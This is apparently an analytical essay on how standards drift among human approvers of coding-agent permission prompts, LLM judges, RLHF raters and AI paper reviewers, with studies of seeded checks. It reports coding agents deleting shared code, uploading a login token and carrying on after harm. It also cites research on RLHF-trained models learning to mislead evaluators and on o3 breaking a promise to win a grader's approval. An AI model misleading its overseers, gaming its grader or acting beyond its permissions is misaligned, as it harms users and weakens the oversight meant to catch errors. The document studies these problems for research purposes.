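In a permission prompt, an agent pauses, shows the action it is about to take and waits for a person to approve or reject it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems in real use. Some requests should be rejected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, once misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of a project's code, and another time uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

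The approval prompt usually shows the command but not its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). They point out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. If an attacker has tampered with one of a program's components, an ordinary command to build the program could also copy the user's private keys.

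Like the hospital panel, people see outcomes only for the actions they approve, and they can miss even those. In the reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share who never notice is probably higher, because people can't report harm they don't know about. Agents often don't help users notice, since in 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

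In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a record, the others would struggle to check for drift by judging old requests again, as the hospital panel could.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

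The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. We can't tell whether the earlier prompts caused this fall without knowing how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command. If they chose at random, the early and late groups contained similar people, and something about the session made the late group less vigilant. But Anthropic says only that it swapped in the dangerous command "partway through each session", and it doesn't give the size of either group.

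If the swap always came after the same number of minutes, hasty testers would have clicked through more prompts by then, so more of them would be in the late group. The late group would then block fewer dangerous commands even if nobody had become less vigilant. For example, if careful testers always block 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always block 2%, a group that is 65% careful blocks 17% and a group that is 13% careful blocks 5%. The groups probably didn't differ that much, so vigilance probably did decline, but the decline could be much smaller than it looks.

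Early in a session, before testers had much chance to learn from that session's approvals, they let through about 83% of dangerous commands. This high initial rate is more striking than the increase that followed. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. If they assumed the latter, the result would be a poor guide to how people protect their own files.

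Readers also can't tell from the published results whether later testers had become worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or had changed how readily they approved commands in general, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands.

Anthropic published these results while making the classifier the default for most of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of constant confirmations, but notes that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

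### Why a 97% approval rate proves nothing

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't establish it. Let *q* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *H* the detection rate and *F* the share of harmless prompts that the person rejects. Then

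share of prompts rejected = *qH* + (1 − *q*)*F*

Knowing that the left side is 3% doesn't tell us any of the three numbers on the right. Each of these invented reviewers sees 10,000 prompts and approves 97% of them:

| Invented reviewer | Dangerous prompts | Dangerous prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 100 | 95 | 205 | 95% |
| Clicks at random | 100 | 3 | 297 | 3% |
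| Rejects only dangerous prompts, but misses most of them | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 30% |

The approval rate can also rise without the standard loosening. For example, the careful reviewer's rate would reach 97.7% if the agent improved and proposed 20 dangerous actions instead of 100.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which they reject 39% of the time. But people would probably reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care, because a plan contains many choices that someone might want to change for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a simpler design.

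Developers' own accounts of their habits are better evidence of inattention. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, and 64% of them said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, a habit that doesn't protect against commands whose effects never appear in the code.

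### Approvals that last

Many agents also let people approve a whole class of actions at once. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, OpenAI's agent Codex asked to replace a word in one file, and the user agreed and told it not to ask again about that type of editing command. That approval could cover edits to other files that the user hadn't considered.

These standing permissions are spreading. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks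 only widen an agent's permissions, because no system they studied had a principled way to narrow them.

Here past approvals certainly affect later cases, because the software applies them automatically. Whether this counts as drift depends on why people grant the permission. Someone who allows all Python programs after seeing a few harmless ones has loosened their standard with almost no evidence about later programs. Someone else may knowingly accept more risk to get fewer interruptions, which is a change of goals.

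Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people let Claude Code run with full auto-approval more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people gradually come to trust the agent and switch from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed.

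The rise in interruptions counts against experienced users having stopped paying attention, but it's weak evidence that they are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People usually find out when an agent has misunderstood them, so they can learn to spot it, but they may not get the same feedback about dangerous commands.

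The rise in auto-approval also does not show that individual users changed. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Some of the rise could also come from people discovering that they could change the product's default settings, which required approval for each action.

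### When people write the rules themselves

If people make poor decisions one prompt at a time, setting rules in advance might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, errands and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven exceeded its remit, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

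One group ruled on every action. A second group ruled only on the actions that an AI model didn't approve automatically. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Share approved when asked about actions beyond the remit | Share of all such actions that went ahead |
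|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| An AI model, then the participant | 10 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then usually said yes. Their approvals account for 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Before the simulated day began, participants had said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a rule led the assistant to ask about an action for which the rule-writer had said "never", and the rule-writer approved it in 24 of those cases.

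The 66.8% figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which removed some of the strictest judgments from the count. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, since 60.4% of all excessive actions went ahead when the count included those that "never" rules could have stopped. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, but the result also held among participants who joined before that.

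Yan's data don't show why rule-writers approved more. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. It's also debatable how many of the approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the assistant's instructions but which many travellers would probably welcome.

### Disagreement about which actions are risky

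Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure disagreement about risk on 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Three raters labelled each one as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.52. Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

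Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If chance alone would produce agreement 40% of the time, for example, a kappa of 0.52 would mean agreement 71% of the time.

However, the raters were AI models, not people. Turan had instructed them to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan also deliberately chose many hard cases. The result makes it plausible that sensible people would disagree about borderline commands, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

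### Fatigue, rarity, trust or precedent

Fatigue is the usual explanation for careless approvals, and it fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Turan also simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but tires and eventually catches only 20%. When the reviewer started to tire after 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through if every action was sent for review, compared with 42% if only the riskiest 64% were sent. If people tire as Turan assumed, reviewing every action can be less safe than reviewing only the riskier ones.

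But Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is worse than Turan's exhausted reviewer did. Fatigue within the session can't explain that. It also doesn't easily explain why Yan's rule-writers approved more of the excessive actions than people who ruled on every action, even though the rule-writers saw far fewer prompts.

The rarity of dangerous commands could explain both why testers caught few of them at first and why they caught even fewer later. People who rarely see a dangerous command at work may start out expecting none, and 50 harmless prompts would strengthen that expectation. People searching for targets in laboratory experiments also miss more of them when they are rare, though they missed 30% of the rarest targets, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

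Some of the leniency may be justified. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its models' actions through its public API are irreversible. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If one approval prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read carefully, a reviewer would spend about 42 hours reading for each dangerous command found. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much damage the command would do.

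Wu and colleagues found signs, though, that people are less careful when more is at stake, which suggests that their trust is not well judged. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from one point in time, and the developers who knew of such problems may differ from the others in other ways.

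Manual approval doesn't always prevent serious harm. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people may choose different settings for different work, so these figures don't show how much harm the choice of reviewer caused.

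Much of this evidence would also fit if reviewers learned their standards from past approvals. Someone who has approved a hundred commands may judge the next by its resemblance to them, as the hospital panel did with its agents. That could explain why Anthropic's testers became more lenient and why experienced users grant more freedom. But fatigue, rarity and trust would produce the same trends, and none of these studies separates them from precedent. Standing permissions let software apply old approvals to new cases, but they don't show that past approvals change how people judge the prompts they still see.

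### How to isolate the effect of past approvals

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying what people approve while keeping everything else the same.

1. Tell all participants how often each type of command causes damage, so that their own run of approvals gives them no new evidence about the risk.
2. On the first day, show everyone 60 prompts, including 20 commands to delete files. For one group, chosen at random, each deletion is slightly riskier than the last, though all are acceptable. For a second group, all 20 deletions carry the same low risk. Everything the agent does succeeds.
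3. Have a third group read the same increasingly risky deletions and summarise each one without ruling on it.
4. On the next day, have everyone rule on the same new commands in random order. Some delete files and others send data elsewhere, and both types include harmless and clearly dangerous examples.
5. Tell half of each group that a new, untested agent is proposing the second day's commands.

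| Explanation | What should happen on the second day |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | All groups recover overnight and make similar rulings |
| Rare danger | The groups that made rulings are equally lenient, because danger was equally rare for both |
| Trust in the agent | People are stricter with the new agent |
| A standard learned from approvals | The group that approved increasingly risky deletions approves more dangerous deletions than the other two, even with the new agent |

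The third group, who only read the riskier deletions, matters because seeing different cases can itself shift people's judgments, as it did with the coloured dots. If this group became just as lenient as the people who approved those deletions, the cause would be seeing the commands rather than approving them. If people also became more lenient about the dangerous data transfers, they probably relaxed in general instead of learning a standard for deletions.

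Such a study wouldn't need to be unusually large. Suppose each person sees one dangerous deletion, and learning from approvals lowers the share who block it from 17% to 10%. With about 370 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Three groups would require about 1,110 people, slightly more than Anthropic recruited, though comparing the old and new agents would require more.

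## Automated reviewers trained on past human decisions

Developers build many automated judges to predict what people approved before, so past approvals clearly shape their decisions. In human reviewers, it is hard to show that past approvals shape the next one.

### How rulings become a judge

The usual recipe has four steps.

1. Developers collect cases together with people's rulings on them.
2. They fit a model that predicts the ruling from the case.
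3. They test the model on rulings it hasn't seen, and report the share it predicts correctly as its accuracy.
4. They use the model to screen new cases, or to train another AI system by rewarding the outputs that the model scores highly.

Developers can also skip the second step and give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging, but they usually still test it against people's rulings.

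None of these steps uses ground truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) formalizes the problem: if developers treat human labels as the truth, a judge's measured error rates reflect how often it disagrees with the labeller rather than how often it is wrong.

Suppose reviewers rule on 1,000 drafted prescriptions, 250 of which are dangerous. They reject 150 of the dangerous ones and approve the other 100, which all conflict with an allergy recorded on a page the reviewers never open. They also approve all 750 safe prescriptions.

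| Judge | Reported accuracy (agreement with reviewers) | True accuracy | Dangerous prescriptions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reviewers exactly | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Rejects all 250 dangerous prescriptions and no others | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who relied on reported accuracy would choose the worse judge and record the better judge's 100 extra catches as false rejections. The damage comes from the reviewers all making the same mistake. If they had missed 100 dangerous prescriptions at random, the model would have found no pattern to copy and might have become more accurate than the reviewers.

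Developers who know how often reviewers err can sometimes correct for those errors when estimating a judge's accuracy. The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, both among truly bad cases and among truly good ones. A judge that learned from those reviewers violates this assumption. For the first judge in the table, the correction would imply that it catches every dangerous prescription and wrongly rejects −13% of the safe ones. A negative rate is impossible, so the error is easy to see here, but if a judge copied only some of the reviewers' mistakes, the correction could produce a wrong figure that looked reasonable.

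### A pipeline that takes the auditor as the truth

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a major Chinese logistics carrier used for 22 days on 3,349 cases. The company's auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Software recorded two expert auditors handling 555 cases, and a language model turned the usable records into written rules. Over eight rounds, the developers compared the rules' verdicts with the auditors', grouped the errors by cause, added missing rules, and fixed those that were wrong or in conflict. A curator also wrote an ordinary computer program based on such rules and kept revising it while it was in use.

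The program recommends a verdict, and an auditor makes the final decision. The developers score the program against that decision and use the result to guide the next revision. Zha and colleagues call the auditor's decision "natural ground truth at zero marginal cost".

Comparison with auditors did expose real mistakes. In one round, agreement fell from 90% to 70% because a new rule relied on a liability code displayed in the company's software. The experts knew that the code could have changed during the audit itself, but no document mentioned this. The next round fixed the rule.

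But agreement is a forgiving measure when people approve most cases.

| Cases | Agreement if it approved everything | Agreement of the program | Share of auditors' rejections that the program also rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used in development | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| 1,462 held back | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |
| 139 from a separate test | 77.0% | 74.1% | 28% |

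On the cases held back from development, the program beat automatic approval by 0.7 percentage points, which is well within the statistical uncertainty. Most cases reach a default rule that approves whatever the earlier rules haven't settled. When the developers sent those cases to a language model instead, agreement on the held-back set fell to 74.4%, and the number of rejected cases that auditors had approved rose from 59 to 140. Zha and colleagues count all of these as false rejections. Many probably were, but the data can't show how many of these appeals the auditors had wrongly approved. A comment in the program's code recommends erring toward rejection, because staff can revisit a rejection but can't reverse an approval, yet the default rule approves every unsettled case.

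The auditors also see the program's advice before they decide. Zha and colleagues consider this the most important caveat about using the auditors' decisions to evaluate the program. Suppose auditors working alone would agree with the program 75% of the time. If they deferred to it in a fifth of the remaining cases, agreement would rise to 80% even if the program hadn't improved. Zha and colleagues propose measuring this effect by having some auditors decide without seeing the advice, though this wouldn't reveal errors that the auditors make on their own.

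The plan is to eventually let cases skip human review when the program's confidence is high. On the separate test, the program's confidence was high for 70% of the verdicts that matched the auditors' and for 64% of those that didn't. Skipping review on that basis would remove the auditors' corrections from many of the cases that need them.

### Systems that learn what reviewers approve

A judge's mistakes matter more when it trains another system, because that system can learn to produce whatever the judge fails to catch. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a judge to imitate people's ratings and then train a language model to score well with the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that this method can conflate: whether an output is correct,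 whether a person with limited time approves it, and whether the judge that imitates such people approves it. Training directly raises the judge's approval, and developers hope that human approval and correctness rise with it.

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to check each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The question-answering model was trained with either of two judges, one built for the task and the other from general ratings of chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

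| Task and judge | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judge | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general judge | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved. With the task-specific judge, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so their errors weren't due to laziness. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of these tests.

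The reviewers' standard may not have changed in these experiments. They caught a smaller share of errors because the errors became harder to see. A panel that tracked only its approval rate would conclude that the products had improved.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem. But the models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have done better.

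*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models come to pursue the grader's approval itself. The researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task by breaking the promise.

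| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding tests where the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Conflicts between users and company leaders, which involved no grader, showed much less change over the run. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

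Graders in this kind of training often check facts, such as whether code runs, so the result isn't specific to judges that imitate people. But it suggests that if such a judge has inherited a lax standard, a model that pursues the judge's approval could meet only that standard, even if it knew that its developers wanted something stricter, and still get excellent scores.

### People change their criteria as they grade

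The human rulings, treated as fixed so far, can also change, because people often work out what they want while they are labelling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automated checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

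Some of the change was learning. One participant realised only after seeing several outputs that it mattered whether the model could take a company's name from a hashtag. Other changes look more like drift in the sense used here. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then wanted to pass outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. They had moved the standard towards what the model could do, much as NASA's reviewers came to judge O-ring damage by previous damage. One of the two also followed precedent within a single session, twice giving a bad grade to an output that seemed fine in order to be consistent with earlier grades.

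A follow-up, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, often by adding points about formatting and readability. It raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or whether they were reacting to the particular outputs they saw. Grading the same outputs again a month later would help answer that, but Shankar and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, with no later regrading.

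Simpler tasks probably leave less room for drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small photographs, and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first 100 photographs to the last 100.

### Retrain the judge or leave it alone

If people's standards change, developers must either retrain the automated reviewer on recent decisions or keep the old one, and both choices can go wrong.

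Retraining an automated judge on reviewers' decisions passes on their drift, and can add to it if the reviewers see the judge's recommendations. Suppose that reviewers working alone would reject 60 of every month's 100 bad cases, and that a judge trained on their decisions learns to reject 80% of those 60, or 48. The reviewers then start to see its recommendations. They accept all its rejections, but when it approves a bad case they would have rejected, they approve it too half the time. They now reject 54 bad cases a month instead of 60.

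| | Bad cases auditors reject | Bad cases the next judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors working alone | 60 | 48 |
| First month with advice | 54 | 43 |
| Second month with advice | 52 | 41 |
| Long run | 50 | 40 |

Each new judge reproduces 80% of the latest rejections, so testing it against those rejections never reveals the decline in the number of bad cases rejected. That number stops falling at 50 only because the auditors still overrule the judge half the time. If they always accepted its decisions, the number would fall by a fifth with every retraining.

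A judge that stays fixed avoids this loop but can fall behind. The website Arena asks visitors to compare answers from two AI models, and some of those models stayed unchanged for long periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used these unchanged models to measure how voters' standards shifted. Outright rejections of the same pairs of models rose at a rate of about 21 percentage points a year, from a base of 17.1%. A judge trained at the start would soon approve many answers that people no longer accepted.

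Whether the voters were right to become stricter depends on what the judge is for. A user choosing a chatbot has good reason to expect more once better ones exist. But better chatbots don't make an old answer more dangerous, so they aren't a reason to be stricter about whether an answer is safe to act on. The voters also wrote new prompts over time, so part of the rise could come from harder questions. In either case, developers who pool acceptable-or-not labels from different years are mixing different standards.

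A change in people's standards can also make an automated evaluator look better than it is. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves. Between the waves, the researchers fitted an evaluator to each person's first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. Ratings could rise in the second wave because the ideas were better or because people had become more generous. To correct for changes in generosity, the researchers had each person rate the same control idea in both waves and subtracted any change in its rating from the second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas.

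A fixed judge isn't necessarily more accurate than human reviewers. For example, a frozen rater kept rewarding elaborate prose after ICLR's human reviewers had apparently stopped. A disagreement between the judge and reviewers also doesn't show whether the judge, the reviewers or the system under review changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem statistically.

It is also hard to keep a judge fixed when another company runs the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and one version became unavailable during the study. Two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation measures whether a judge ranks essays in the right order, so it can't show that the judge puts the pass mark in the wrong place.

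Rewriting a judge's instructions may not change its standard either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been flawed, but probably too few to explain such low figures. As with the hospital panel's minutes, a judge's written criteria can differ from the standard it applies.

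### When models learn from models

Human rulings are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to produce the training material and to judge it. Under the theory of iterated learning, a chain of learners with no outside evidence should drift towards what the learners already expect. In the chains of language models that Guo and colleagues ran, the text became more consistently structured and then less so. When the first texts were artificially regular, the measure of structure still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33, so the removal of messy data does not fully explain the early rise.

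The filter that prevented the decline used a larger language model, rather than people, to score how useful each passage was for particular tasks. Guo and colleagues got a similar result with a scoring model from a different family, which makes it less likely that the filter simply favoured text resembling the scoring model's own. This is encouraging for automated checks that can be tested against a definite task, but a reviewer judging whether an action is acceptably risky usually has no such task.

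*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that when models judge models, and further models judge those judgments, they can increasingly agree with each other while drifting away from human or practical standards. The survey offers little measurement of this effect, but two studies have measured weaknesses that would make it likely.

One weakness of automated reviewers is leniency. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs and then check one another's feedback. Most models accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the wrong feedback. If a judge with those rates screened training material that was 80% good, the good share would rise only to about 84%.

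The other is shared error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges with correlated errors are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, as Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 4.6, and no number of judges would reach five. In up to 28% of comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

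### AI paper reviewers and planted errors

With scientific papers, researchers can test whether an automated reviewer agrees with past decisions and whether it finds errors they planted, then compare the two results directly.

Past human decisions are an unreliable standard for training AI reviewers. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed on 23% of papers, so an AI reviewer that matched one committee on more than 77% would agree with it more often than the other committee did. Reviewers with opposite habits can also have the same agreement rate. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, tested several AI reviewing systems on 24 accepted and 24 rejected papers. A system that rejected everything, or accepted everything, would have matched half of those decisions. One system did reject nearly every accepted paper, although most of the systems give no explicit verdict and the result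 depends on how one infers it. Most systems treated between 25% and 55% of their criticisms of accepted papers as grounds for rejection, while the senior reviewers who made the real decisions had treated none of the official criticisms of those papers that way. Jin acknowledges that those decisions are noisy too, so some of the AI criticisms that seem excessive may have been right.

Experts can assess reviewers without relying on the verdict by rating each criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while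 human reviews averaged nearly nine, which may have raised the AI's percentage. Two AI reviewers also raised the same points more often than two humans did (21% against 3%), so adding AI reviewers would bring in fewer new criticisms than adding people.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested the same AI reviewers in two ways. They first took pairs of conference papers in which one had done better by citations, decisions or review scores. They counted a reviewer as right if it made more comments on the one that had done worse, so guessing would be right half the time. They then planted errors in other papers, such as false claims, faulty reasoning and altered equations.

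| AI reviewer | Picked the weaker paper | Caught planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5 | 83% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a single prompt | 80% | 31.0% |
| Reviewer3, a commercial system | 80% | 26.5% |

The three reviewers perform about equally when judged by human signals of quality, but the best catches more than twice as many planted errors as either of the others. An AI reviewer can apparently pick up what makes a paper look weak to the research community without finding most of its mistakes. The best reviewer caught only 47% of the small mathematical changes, compared with 85% of the errors in experimental design. Six models running in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, so the errors they each missed overlapped only in part.

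Planted errors may be easy for language models to notice, because one model wrote them and another checked them. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 by hand, they judged 33 to be genuine errors. The test also favors reviewers that comment on everything. OpenAIReview made about 19 comments on each conference paper and the single prompt made fewer than four, while Reviewer3 is designed to report only a few high-priority problems. Experts would have to check the comments on unaltered passages to tell whether a reviewer catches more planted errors because it is better or because it comments more.

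## External checks that keep reviewers accurate

Researchers planted errors in papers and found a difference between AI reviewers that had not shown up when they measured agreement with past decisions. The planted errors served as an anchor because the researchers knew the right answers without asking any reviewer. Fixed reference cases, later outcomes, outside auditors and mathematical proofs can also serve as anchors. Anchors only help if someone acts on the results. In the earlier drift model, *k* is the share of the error that a panel corrects, so *k* stays at zero if the panel measures its mistakes but changes nothing.

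### Planted weapons in airport luggage

Airports use seeded cases heavily. Screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun, so software adds the X-ray image of a weapon to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1–4%. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. It also records the planted images that screeners miss, and European Union rules require extra training for those who miss too many.

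In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79% of these tests. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

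The planted images therefore measure a real skill but overstate the screeners' accuracy, since screeners caught a larger share of them than of the real items. This may be partly because some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners rated 34% as showing a visual fault, such as a weapon that seems to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They knew that every image contained a plant, so they would probably notice fewer of these signs at work. But if screeners caught every image in that 34%, the airport's overall hit rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones.

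Screeners may also come to recognise the images. The average hit rate at the airport in the larger study rose during the study, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity. A screener there saw about 345 planted images every six months, or 2,760 over the four years. The images came from two collections of about 1,000, each with four views of every object. Without replacements, the screener would have seen each object five or six times, but the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year.

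The data also lacked a usable count of false alarms, so they can't show whether screeners raised their hit rate by getting better at spotting weapons or by changing their criterion and flagging more bags of every kind. Buser and colleagues recommend that airports keep running covert tests, partly because a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted image may wrongly assume it is safe.

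### Pre-marked answers in school exams

To monitor examiners, exam boards in England have senior examiners choose some pupils' answers before marking begins and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. Software then mixes these answers into examiners' work, typically as about 5% of the total. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

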